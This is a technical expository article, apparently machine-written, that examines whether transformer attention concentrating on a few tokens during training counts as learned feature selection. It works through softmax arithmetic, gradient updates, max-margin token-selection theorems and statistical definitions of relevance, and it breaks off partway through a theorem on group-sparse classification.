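# Concentration of transformer attention on a few tokens during training, and whether it is learned feature selection

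## How attention weights are set, and what feature selection means

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and produces a prediction, such as the next word or a label for the whole text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their central operation is attention, which computes, at each position in the sequence, a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. Training shapes the weights. They are nearly equal early in training, but later a few positions often receive most of the total weight and the rest receive almost none.

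Researchers start from the same few equations but disagree about whether the concentration of attention on a few tokens is learned feature selection. Some have proved, for simplified transformers and data of known structure, that training moves attention weight onto the parts of the input that determine the correct answer. They call this feature selection, a term from statistics. Others have shown that training can concentrate weight even when no part of the input is more useful than another, and that much of the weight in real models goes to tokens that carry little information.

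### From text to attention weights

A transformer first splits text into tokens, typically words or parts of words (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024, *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*). A learned dictionary maps each token to an embedding, a list of numbers representing a point in a space of many dimensions.

Attention multiplies each token's embedding by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The query belongs to the token receiving information, the key belongs to a token that may supply it, and the value is the content supplied. To score a token, the network takes the dot product of the query and key (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results) and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this formula with the original Transformer in 2017 (Roffo, 2025, *The Origin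 of Self-Attention*). An attention head is one unit that performs this computation, and a full model runs many heads side by side and in successive layers.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into shares. For T tokens with scores s₁ to s_T, the attention weight of token i is

αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_T)).

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Adding the same number to all four scores leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

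The word "weight" has two meanings here. An attention weight is the share of attention given to a token, which the network computes anew for each input. The query-key and output-value weights are learned parameters that stay fixed once training ends. The query-key weights determine how the attention weights depend on the input, and the output-value weights turn the attended tokens into a prediction.

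### How large a gap a high weight needs

Suppose that exactly one of T tokens is informative, meaning that the correct output depends on it under the process that generated the data. Suppose also that the other T − 1 tokens all have the same score, and that the informative token's score exceeds theirs by g. This difference is the logit gap ("logit" is the usual name for a score before softmax). Subtracting the common score from every token leaves the weights as they were. Each uninformative token then contributes e^0 = 1 to the denominator and the informative one contributes e^g, so its weight is

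e^g / (e^g + T − 1).

A desired weight p requires a gap of g = ln(p(T − 1)/(1 − p)). With T = 1,000 and p = 0.9, this is ln(9 × 999), or about 9.1. The leftover weight in the table below is the attention mass, or total attention weight, on the uninformative tokens.

| Logit gap, T = 1,000 | Weight on the informative token | Leftover weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
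| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the informative token's attention score is 5 higher than that of each of 999 other tokens, it gets 148 times the weight of any one of them, but together they still get 87% of the total weight. Each tenfold increase in input length adds about 2.3 to the gap in scores needed for a given weight, so a fixed gap gives the informative token less weight as inputs grow. This effect is known as dispersion.

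A similar calculation applies when scores are less uniform. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that if every target token outscores each of N other tokens by at least some gap, those other tokens together receive at most N times e^(−gap) of the attention. With 999 other tokens, a gap of 9.2, only slightly more than the exact figure for uniform scores, is enough to keep their share to 0.1. The proof also splits the gap into a margin and an overall scale that multiplies all scores. A head can therefore rank the informative token first and still average almost evenly over all tokens if its scores are small.

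The differences between attention scores are small at the start of training. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, observed near-uniform attention at this stage and attributed it to random initial parameters centred on zero. In the example, the informative token therefore begins with a weight of about 0.001, and training has to produce the entire score gap of 9.1.

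### The gradient that moves the scores

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, by a step size η times the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives what this implies for attention scores.

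Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. A token helps if its value vᵢ points against u, so we define its helpfulness as rᵢ = −u·vᵢ. This is the rate at which the loss falls as token i's weight increases, with the other weights held fixed.

The other weights cannot hold still, however, because the total must remain 1. If the score of token i rises by a tiny amount δ, softmax raises that token's weight by αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)δ and lowers the weight of every other token j by αᵢαⱼδ. Multiplying each change in weight by the helpfulness of the token concerned, and adding up, gives a fall in the loss of δαᵢ(rᵢ − R), where R is the average helpfulness of all tokens under their present attention weights. One step of gradient descent on the scores is therefore

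change in sᵢ = η × αᵢ × (rᵢ − R).

A token's score rises in proportion to its current attention weight multiplied by how much more its value lowers the loss than the weighted average of the values does. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference an advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the formula has exactly the same form as a standard reinforcement learning update that makes actions with above-average reward more probable.

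Much of the later disagreement is about which of the two factors dominates. The bracket measures how useful the token is, while αᵢ measures only how much weight it already has, for whatever reason. Even so, αᵢ has a large effect on the update. If the informative token in the earlier 1,000-token input has a helpfulness of 1 and the others have 0, the first update to its score is about 0.001η. The update grows to 0.25η, about 250 times larger, when the token's weight reaches one half, then shrinks to about 0.01η at a weight of 0.99.

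It is a simplification to treat attention scores as if gradient descent adjusted them directly. In a real transformer, gradient descent changes the query-key weights, so a step that raises one token's score also shifts the scores of tokens with similar keys, in this input and in others.

### Why an early lead feeds on itself

An example with four tokens can show the effect of the αᵢ factor. Tokens A and B are equally helpful, and C and D do not help at all. By chance, A starts with twice the weight of each of the others. The step size is 1, and the average helpfulness R is 0.6.

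| Token | Weight before | Helpfulness | Change in score | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | +0.08 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.17 |

The update lowers the weights of C and D, as it should. But it raises A's score twice as much as B's, even though B is just as good, so the ratio of A's weight to B's grows from 2 to about 2.17.

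The values change in the same step. The gradient for a value is the token's attention weight times u, so a token with more weight receives a larger correction. If u has length 1 and keeps its direction, A's helpfulness rises from 1 to 1.4 and B's from 1 to 1.2. At the next update, A's score gains 0.20 and B's gains 0.05, a ratio of nearly four to one. A is now the more useful token because it had more weight. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop between routing and content. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, call the tendency polarization and compare it to replicator dynamics, the equations biologists use to model how types with above-average fitness take over a population.

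A token with a large weight can even gain score faster than a more helpful token for a while. Suppose A has a weight of 0.7 and a helpfulness of 0.8, B has a weight of 0.1 and a helpfulness of 1, and C and D are useless as before. A's score rises by 0.098 and B's by only 0.034. If the values never changed, B would recover, because once C and D had lost nearly all their weight, the average helpfulness would be above 0.8 and A's score would begin to fall. But if the values train at the same speed as the scores, A's helpfulness reaches 1.5 after a single step and B's reaches 1.1, so A then has both the larger weight and the greater helpfulness. Whether the token that was more helpful at the start ends up with the most weight can therefore depend on how fast the values train relative to the scores.

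### What statisticians mean by feature selection

Feature selection, an older problem from statistics, is the task of finding the subset of input variables on which the output depends. For example, a study of gene activity may record 6,000 to 60,000 variables for fewer than 100 patients, and the researcher wants to know which of them bear on the disease (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003, *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*). Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, define the target precisely as the smallest subset such that the outcome is independent of all the other variables given those in the subset. *Gene Hunting with Knockoffs for Hidden Markov Models* (2017) defines the complementary concept, a null variable, as one that is independent of the outcome given all the other variables.

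The phrase "given all the other variables" matters because correlation with the answer is not enough to justify selecting a feature, whether it is a token or a gene. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability, but only because older children have bigger feet and read better. Given age, shoe size adds nothing, so a correct procedure leaves it out.

Guyon and Elisseeff also distinguish relevant variables from useful ones. A subset that predicts well may omit many relevant variables because they are redundant. Suppose a film review contains the word "dreadful" twice. A head that puts all its weight on one occurrence predicts as well as one that splits its weight between the two, but it has not found everything relevant. The definition in Candès and colleagues has no unique answer for exact duplicates either, since each copy is null given the other. The same applies to tokens A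 and B above, so the collapse onto A is not in itself an error of selection, but it would be if A and B carried different information and the task needed both.

Statistical selection also has a measure of error. Candès and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of selected variables that are null. The nearest counterpart for attention is the weight left on irrelevant tokens, although softmax itself doesn't guarantee that this weight will be small.

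### Tokens, positions, directions and new features

Papers on attention use "selection" for several different achievements, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

Attention can select a token for its content, regardless of position, or select a position regardless of which token is there. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies selection by content, ranking tokens by how well their values agree with the correct label. Urrutia and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of selection by shuffling the tokens. A positional head's attention pattern stays in place, while a symbolic head's pattern moves with the tokens. They trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two similarly structured puzzles. In one, a number gives how many places to step back; in the other, a letter identifies the pair to look for. The number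 puzzle required both kinds of head, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones. Accuracy peaked only once each head had become purely positional or purely symbolic.

In Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025), *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, the head also has to find positions. The input consists of several groups of variables, and the label depends on the same single group in every sample. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) also fixes the relevant positions across all inputs, but reports that the learning dynamics closely resemble those of an earlier task in which the positions vary.

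A feature can also be a direction in embedding space. In the task that Marion and colleagues devised, one token determines the output, and its position changes from input to input. The head has to learn one direction along which that token stands out and another onto which the token is projected to give the answer. In a sentiment task, the first direction might encode "an opinion word in the second sentence" and the other whether the opinion is favourable. Neither has to match a single coordinate of the embedding, so finding them means combining many coordinates rather than choosing among them. Guyon and Elisseeff would call that feature construction. Zhang and colleagues prove in one theorem both that attention finds the right group and that the value parameters line up with the direction that separates the labels.

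Feature learning, finally, usually means change in a network's internal representations during training, a usage that *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) attributes to earlier work. Changes in the embeddings, even large ones, and concentration of a head's weight on one token can each occur without the other. The order of learning may also differ. In shallow feedforward networks, which have no attention, one gradient step on the input layer is often enough to learn the features before the output layer trains. For the transformer task in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), a single step on the attention parameters worked only after the output layer had partly trained. This may be because every bracket in the gradient formula is close to zero until the later parameters distinguish helpful values from unhelpful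 ones.

### How far classical selection and attention agree

Roffo argues that feature selection and self-attention both rely on a matrix of pairwise affinities. The main example is Infinite Feature Selection, a 2015 method that Roffo co-created. It treats each variable as a node in a network and fills a matrix A with the strength of the link between each pair, based for instance on their correlation. It then adds up A + A² + A³ and so on, which includes indirect links through chains of any length, and ranks the variables by their totals. Roffo argues that a self-attention layer is a version of this method that stops after A, so it uses only direct links, with affinities computed from queries and keys.

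Attention and Infinite Feature Selection share a form of computation, but this gives weaker support to the claim that attention selects features in the statistical sense. The unsupervised form of Infinite Feature Selection doesn't use the label, so a highly ranked variable is well connected to the others, but the label may not depend on it. In attention, the loss shapes the affinities during training. The use of an affinity matrix in both methods doesn't show that either one finds the variables that matter.

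Roffo also concedes the main difference, which is that classical methods typically produce one ranking for the whole data set, whereas attention computes new weights for every input. This matters in the task from Marion and colleagues, where the position of the informative token varies between samples. The lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, has to use the same positions for all samples. No fixed position warrants a large coefficient, and linear predictors do no better than always predicting zero. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, extended the task to inputs of varying length and proved that softmax attention can reach the lowest error any method could achieve.

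Statisticians have begun to model this kind of choice. In *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each observation has its own relevant rows (one row per token, say), while all observations share the same regression effects. Attention locates the rows and the value matrix contains the effects, so the method can find relevant rows in a new observation without knowing its outcome. The paper's localization theorems show that suitable query-key weights exist, but not that training finds them.

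This contrast has exceptions. *Neural Greedy Pursuit for Feature Selection* (2022) proposes a method that picks one subset of features for a whole population, but it notes that local methods select features for each sample individually. In the group task of Zhang and colleagues, the correct group is the same for every input, so attention there selects one fixed group, as a classical method would.

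### Four questions

To call concentrated attention feature selection is to make several claims at once. They come apart into four questions:

1. Does the attention mass land on informative tokens?
2. Does it land there because they are informative?
3. Does the output depend on them?
4. Does the choice hold on new inputs?

Researchers can measure whether attention concentrates on informative tokens if they know which tokens are informative. The designer of a synthetic task knows this, and for such tasks, those who view concentration as feature selection can often prove that attention concentrates on the informative tokens. Their critics point to language models, where heavy weight often falls on attention sinks, tokens (frequently the first) that carry little information.

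Testing whether attention concentrates on a token because it is informative requires a comparison with training in which no token is more informative than another. Varre and colleagues analysed a simplified model of this kind under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With a standard classification loss, the weight still converged to a single token, although solutions that spread the weight would have worked as well. A head may therefore concentrate on an informative token for reasons unrelated to its information. The answer may also depend on the task. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, show that selection is redundant when a straight line is the best way to separate two classes. Selection becomes essential when the task is to remove noise from points that belong to several clusters, because the head must then identify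 which cluster each point came from. Linear attention, a simpler variant without softmax, mixes the clusters in fixed proportions and cannot come close to the best possible error.

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token's effect on the head's output depends on both. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.009, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.1, about eleven times as long. Attention weight alone therefore doesn't prove that a token is influential or irrelevant. Those who interpret concentrated attention as feature selection expect the model's answer to stay the same when low-weight tokens are removed, but critics who think much of the high weight has little effect on the output have no reason to expect this.

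The theorem in Zhang and colleagues covers new samples from the distribution the head trained on. Inputs of a different length or composition are a harder test, and the result depends on the kind of selection. Urrutia and colleagues found that their models could solve the letter puzzle, which relies on symbolic heads, on much longer sequences than the number puzzle, which needs positional heads.

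## The case for selection: training separates the best-scoring token from the rest

The selection view took its present mathematical form in 2023, when Tarzanagh and colleagues proved in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* that gradient descent on the attention parameters of a small model can push the attention weights towards choosing one token per input. They also showed that the parameters move in the direction that separates the chosen tokens from the others by the widest margin. Several later proofs use the same model, and the main objection to it concerns the definition of the best token.

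### The model and its token scores

The model is

f(X) = vᵀXᵀ softmax(XWᵀp).

The rows of X are the embeddings x₁ to x_T of the input's tokens. The matrix W turns each embedding into a key kᵢ = Wxᵢ, and p is a single query vector, which in a real transformer would belong to a special classification token or a trainable prompt. Token i's attention score is the dot product kᵢ·p. The prediction head v stands in for the output-value weights and reduces each token to one number, v·xᵢ. The output f(X) is the average of these numbers, weighted by attention, and its sign gives the predicted label, +1 or −1.

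For an input with correct label Y, Tarzanagh and colleagues define the token score of token i as γᵢ = Y(v·xᵢ). This score measures how strongly the token's content pushes the prediction towards the correct label, whereas the attention score determines how much weight the token receives. The optimal token is the one with the highest token score. Within one input, token scores are proportional to the helpfulness rᵢ in the earlier gradient formula, because the loss depends on the head's output only through Y f(X).

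In the main theorems, only p is trained, while v and W stay fixed. The paper proves that training W instead of p gives equivalent dynamics, so fixing v is the important restriction. With v fixed, a token cannot become more helpful merely because it already has weight, which removes half of the feedback loop between scores and values. If all tokens in an input had the same token score, every bracket in the gradient formula would be zero and p would not move. Concentration in this model therefore requires some tokens to be more useful than others to the head v, which makes the model a favourable setting for the selection view.

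### Why the parameters grow while their direction settles

Y f(X) is the average of the token scores, weighted by attention. It can't exceed the highest token score, and it equals that score only if the optimal token has all the weight. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so no finite p reaches that score. When the optimal tokens can be separated from the rest, lengthening p in a suitable direction always lowers the loss slightly, and p can grow without limit.

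To describe the direction, Tarzanagh and colleagues pick one token from each input and look for the shortest p such that

p·(k_chosen − k_other) ≥ 1

for every other token in every input. The left side is the logit gap between the chosen token and a rival. This has the form of a support vector machine, a classical method that separates two classes of points by the widest possible margin, except that here the separation is between tokens of the same input. The shortest vector with a gap of at least 1 everywhere also points in the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given length.

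Training favours this direction because leftover weight shrinks exponentially with the gap. If the smallest gap is 10 in one direction and 9 in another, the leftover weights differ by a factor of about 2.7. If p becomes ten times longer, the gaps are 100 and 90, and the factor is about 22,000. As p grows, the smallest gap therefore determines most of the remaining loss.

The exponential comes from softmax, so the result holds for any sufficiently smooth loss that falls as Y f(X) rises, even a linear one. The loss does affect which inputs p is biased towards at first. A linear loss biases it towards inputs whose optimal tokens have high token scores, while the logistic loss, the standard one for two-class problems, biases it towards inputs where those scores are low.

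The simplest example in the paper has one input with three tokens. Two non-optimal tokens have keys (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the optimal token has key (−0.1, 1). A vector p = (p₁, p₂) must satisfy −0.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 to beat the first rival and −1.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 to beat the second. The shortest vector that meets the first condition is (−0.1, 1)/1.01, or about (−0.10, 0.99). Its gap over the token at (1, 0) is about 1.10, so the second condition holds with room to spare, and the token at (0, 0) alone fixes the direction. Multiplying this solution by larger and larger numbers gives these attention weights:

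| Multiple of the margin solution | Weight on (0, 0) | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (−0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.802 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

At a multiple of 5, the leftover weight is about 0.011. A vector of the same length along (−1.1, 1), directly away from the token at (1, 0), also ranks the optimal token first. But its gap over (0, 0) is only 3.7, and its leftover weight is about 0.024. In the paper's simulations, gradient descent from several starting points turned towards the margin solution.

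### What the theorems cover, and where gradient descent can go wrong

The most general guarantee is for the regularization path, which tracks the p with the lowest loss within a length limit R as R grows. If every input has a single best token that can be separated from the rest, the direction of this path converges to the margin solution for the best tokens, whatever the other tokens' scores. The path is a stand-in for gradient descent, with R standing for training time. But the path has the lowest-loss p at each R by definition, while gradient descent may not find that p.

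The guarantees for gradient descent itself are narrower. If the non-optimal tokens in each input all have the same token score, the length of p goes to infinity from any starting point. If there is also only one training input, the direction of p converges to the margin solution for that input's optimal token. The restriction to one input is necessary, because Tarzanagh and colleagues constructed a case with two inputs of two tokens each, in two dimensions, where different starting points led to different directions.

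Local convergence holds in general. The three keys above illustrate this if the tokens at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1) have token scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The margin solution that selects the middle token is p = (1, 0). Its gap over the token at (0, 0) is exactly 1, which makes that token what the paper calls a neighbour. Its gap over the optimal token is 1.1, so the optimal token is not a neighbour. A chosen token is locally optimal if its token score is higher than those of its neighbours, so the token at (1, 0) is locally optimal even though the token at (−0.1, 1) has a higher score.

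Suppose training starts at p = (40, 0). The attention scores are then 0, 40 and −4, and nearly all the weight is on the locally optimal token. The other two weights are tiny, but the token at (0, 0) has about 55 times as much weight as the optimal token. Each token's contribution to the update is proportional to its weight, so the push away from (0, 0) is much stronger than the pull towards the optimal token. The imbalance gets worse as p lengthens along almost the same direction. The selected token still gives the correct label, so accuracy on this input would not reveal the mistake. If training started at p = 0 instead, the first step would go straight towards the optimal token.

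The local theorem covers all such cases. If p starts out long enough, and close enough in direction to a locally optimal margin solution, gradient descent converges to that direction. Tarzanagh and colleagues ran simulations with four inputs of six tokens each, varying the embedding dimension d from 2 to 500. Attention often failed to settle on single tokens at low d, but at higher d it usually settled on them, almost always in a locally optimal direction. The share of runs that reached the global optimum also rose with d. The average correlation between the trained p and its predicted direction was 0.997. Fewer than 1% of the problems were exceptions, and in those a neighbour typically scored only slightly higher than the selected token.

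*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to self-attention and addressed the problem of local optima by showing that high dimension makes global convergence more likely. For almost all datasets, the optimal tokens can be separated if the embedding dimension d is at least as large as both T − 1 and the number of training inputs n. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and language models don't meet it because they train on far more sequences than they have embedding dimensions. The condition also doesn't depend on whether the chosen tokens are informative, because with that many dimensions the query-key weights can give each input its own query direction and place any one of its tokens first.

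Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, removed the restriction to one input. They assumed small initial parameters, nearly perpendicular tokens and equal scores for the non-optimal tokens. If steps are rescaled according to the size of the gradient, the parameters then converge to the global margin solution from any initial direction. After t steps, the error in direction is at most of order t^(−3/4), so cutting this bound tenfold takes about 22 times as many steps. The weight on the optimal token approaches 1 exponentially fast, so a head can select almost perfectly long before its direction has settled. In their example data, near-perpendicular tokens require the dimension d to be of order n²T² for n inputs of T tokens, which is about a million for 100 inputs of 10 tokens.

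Other work has varied the training method and the task. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, 2024) proved convergence to a margin solution for a family of algorithms that measure the length of p differently from gradient descent, so what counts as the widest margin depends on the optimiser. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses squared error, for which finite parameters may already fit the data. In its minimal attention model, under some technical assumptions, the query-key weights still grow logarithmically with training time and attention settles on the correct match. Selection may also begin early. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that two gradient steps are enough for a simple attention model to focus on the tokens that carry a rare, weak signal.

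### A vision transformer on CIFAR-10

The theory predicts that attention becomes sparse as the attention parameters grow. Tarzanagh and colleagues tested this by training a standard vision transformer from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs. The model divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. They averaged the classification token's attention over 12 heads and measured its spread as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This measure is 256 when all patches have equal weight and 1 when a single patch has all the weight.

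The attention was dense and apparently random in the first epochs, then concentrated on a few salient patches. Its spread fell as the combined query-key matrix of the last layer grew, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that growth and concentration go together in a real network, but weaker evidence of selection. Tarzanagh and colleagues equate the salient patches with optimal tokens only conceptually, and neither quantity they tracked involves token scores, so a head that concentrated on useless patches could produce the same two curves.

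### How much depends on the prediction head

The token score depends on the prediction head v, so "optimal" means optimal for a particular head. In the three-token example, the paper stores the keys in the first two coordinates of each embedding and the token score in the third. Changing the third coordinates or reversing v makes a different token optimal without moving any key. Attention would then separate the new optimal token from the others just as cleanly. If v is badly chosen, the theorems guarantee convergence to the tokens that score best under that bad head.

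In simulations with four inputs, Tarzanagh and colleagues drew the tokens and v at random and set each label by coin flip. The labels didn't depend on the tokens, so no token was informative, but in high dimension attention still usually settled on one token per input. The selected tokens happened to agree with the labels under a random head.

The 2023 paper partly answers this by training v together with p and defining optimal tokens without reference to a given head. Once attention has selected one token per input, the best possible head separates those tokens according to their labels by some label margin. The optimal tokens are the ones that make this margin largest. For example, suppose the first token of every input is Y times a fixed vector a, and all the other tokens are shorter than a. Selecting the first tokens then gives a label margin equal to the length of a, and mixing in any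 other token reduces it. Under this type of condition, v and p each converge to their own margin solution. If the head classifies an input by more than the label margin, p still has to rank that input's selected token first but need not give it the full gap over the other tokens.

This result covers only the regularization path, and the paper lists joint gradient descent as an open problem. Vasudeva and colleagues later solved a special case with two tokens per input, one of which determines the label. The gap between the two token scores grows throughout training, and the attention weight on the label-determining token never falls. The parameters converge in direction much more slowly than with a fixed head. The error bound after t steps is of order 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. They attribute the slowdown to the shrinking step sizes that their proof requires.

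Their proof also requires the label-determining token to be longer than the other one. In the very high dimension they assume, of order n⁴ or more, all tokens are nearly perpendicular, so a token's score after the first step depends almost entirely on its own squared length. An uninformative token would therefore score higher at that point if it were the longer of the two. The theorem shows that joint training can find the informative token, but the assumed data give that token an early advantage that comes mostly from its length.

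In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) found that joint training can send attention to both signal and noise tokens. Each input has one signal token, which indicates the true label, and the rest are noise tokens. A small fraction of the training labels are wrong. After two steps of gradient descent, the model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs almost perfectly. On a mislabelled input, the head has learned from the other examples to count the signal token as evidence against the given label. The signal token's score is therefore negative, and a noise token becomes optimal. For inputs of two tokens, the noise token receives at least 97% of the attention weight. The guarantee for correctly labelled inputs is much weaker. The signal token receives at least an equal share if its length relative to the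 noise tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training inputs n grows.

In all these cases, attention moves towards the token that most reduces the training loss under the current head. That token is informative only if the head has learned something true about the data. Joint training also restores the feedback loop that fixing v removes, and with it the polarization that Varre and colleagues describe.

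### Trained embeddings and signed frequency

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, connect token scores to the data in another way. They also keep the head v fixed, but they train the word embeddings. The head can be an arbitrary vector of length 1 because training can adjust the embeddings to fit it.

Their measure of importance is a word's average signed frequency, c, which is its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens in the dataset. Suppose a dataset of 100 reviews, each 50 tokens long, contains "dreadful" 5 times in positive reviews and 30 times in negative ones. Then c = (5 − 30)/5,000 = −0.005. If "film" appears 40 times in each kind, its signed frequency is 0, so it is irrelevant in the theory.

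Wu and colleagues prove that one gradient step with step size η₀ changes the embedding E of each word as follows, up to an error that shrinks as the dimension grows:

E after = E before + (η₀/2) × c × v.

Because training starts with almost uniform attention and an output near zero, every occurrence of a word in a positive text pushes its embedding along v by about the same amount, and every occurrence in a negative text pushes it equally far the other way. The net push is therefore roughly proportional to the difference between the two counts. After the step, v·E is about η₀c/2. Words typical of positive texts therefore have high token scores in positive texts, words typical of negative texts have high token scores in negative texts, and the choice of v hardly matters any more.

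The second stage freezes these embeddings and trains p by gradient flow. Wu and colleagues assume that every text contains exactly one word that appears only under its label, and that all its other words have a signed frequency of zero. Under these assumptions, the length of p goes to infinity. If its direction converges, the limit gives each text's label-specific word the highest attention score in that text, and p is the margin solution for the words it selects.

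The proof relies on the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss. The first step is so large that the decisive words already produce good predictions under nearly uniform attention. If p later turned attention away from the decisive word in some text, the prediction for that text would fall to about zero, and the loss would rise above its earlier value. Unlike the general local theorem, this argument doesn't require training to start near the right solution.

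Irrelevant words are harder to exclude because one can tie with the decisive word for the top attention score. Wu and colleagues show that the prediction then approaches an average over all the tied words. They prove that p cannot select every word, so if the vocabulary contains only one irrelevant word, p excludes it. They also prove that p selects only decisive words if doing so allows a clearly shorter margin solution than any other selection. They expect this when all decisive words have the same signed frequency, because the length of the solution grows roughly with the square root of the number of selected words.

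Even for two texts of two tokens each, the main theorem requires a step size of at least 64 and an embedding dimension above 10⁴⁴. These conditions are extreme, so the case for applying the result to real models depends on the experiments. Wu and colleagues trained all parameters with a standard optimiser and an embedding dimension of 2,048. The synthetic texts had 256 tokens, of which about 13 on average were relevant, whereas the theorem assumes only one. The most reliable words appeared in texts with their own label 98% of the time, and the least reliable 55%. The more reliable words received higher attention scores.

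The real data were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, averaging 239 words, and a sample of Yelp reviews of similar size and length. For each word, Wu and colleagues plotted the difference between its positive and negative counts, divided by its total occurrences. The dot product of the word's embedding with v rose with this difference, so it was highest for strongly positive words. The dot product with p rose with its absolute value, so words that leaned heavily either way received the most attention. A one-layer model ended training with a loss on the order of 10⁻¹ and a two-layer model with a loss of about 10⁻⁵, but both showed the same pattern.

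These results are the best evidence in this line of work that attention follows information about the label in natural text. But Wu and colleagues made the task easier by removing words that occurred fewer than 50 times, along with punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"). The model therefore could not attend to the most frequent uninformative words.

Signed frequency is also a measure of correlation, and the statistical definition of feature selection requires more than correlation. A word may have a positive signed frequency only because it tends to accompany another word that carries the information, and the first gradient step would still raise its token score in positive texts. Counts of single words also don't capture how words modify each other. One negative IMDB review that Wu and colleagues use as an example begins "It's terrific when a funny movie doesn't make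 smile you". They acknowledge that their theory leaves out such relations between tokens, and conjecture that in deeper models the early layers learn the relations while later layers classify by the frequencies of the resulting combinations.

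## The case for selection: proven limits on the weight of uninformative tokens

The max-margin theorems define the best token through the prediction head, so the token that attention selects need not be informative. Other researchers instead specify which tokens in the data determine the correct output, analyze a model as it trains on that data, and derive an upper limit on the attention weight that remains on the other tokens.

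### From a score gap to a limit on leftover weight

Suppose that q of T tokens are informative, and that each of them outscores each of the other T − q tokens by at least g. Softmax makes weights proportional to e^score, so an uninformative token has at most e^(−g) times the weight of any informative one. At least one informative token has a weight of 1/q or less, because the q weights cannot add up to more than 1. An uninformative token therefore has a weight of at most e^(−g)/q, and all of them together have

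leftover weight ≤ (T − q)e^(−g)/q ≤ (T − q)e^(−g).

The looser form on the right is the earlier bound from *Spatial Induction Heads*. The tighter form depends on the ratio of uninformative to informative tokens as well as on the gap. With 10 informative tokens among 1,000, a gap of 6.9 keeps the weight on uninformative tokens below 0.1, whereas a gap of 9.2 is needed if only one token is informative.

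A proof that uses this inequality has to specify data in which the informative tokens are known, then show how large g becomes during training. Tracking g is the hard part because the query-key and output-value weights change together and each affects the other's gradient. Researchers usually make the problem tractable by choosing data so symmetrical that blocks of parameters stay at zero and a few numbers describe the rest.

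### One relevant group among many

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to a model whose parameters are all trained from zero. Each input consists of D groups of d variables, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The label is the sign of v*·x_r, where x_r contains the variables of the relevant group r and v* is a fixed unit vector. One experiment uses six groups of four variables, and the label depends only on the second group.

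Each group is one token, so T = D and q = 1. The model appends a positional encoding to each token, a vector that identifies the token's position. These encodings are mutually orthogonal, and each has a squared length of (D + 1)/2. A single matrix W replaces the query and key matrices, and a vector v replaces the value matrix. The model computes one output for each token's query and sums the D outputs. Gradient descent trains W and v at the same rate on the population loss, which is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution.

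The theorem sets a target loss ε and requires D to be large compared with the squared logarithm of 1/ε. The number of training steps is of order D³ or 1/(D³ε³), whichever is larger. After that, every query gives the relevant group a weight of at least

1 − exp(−Θ(D)).

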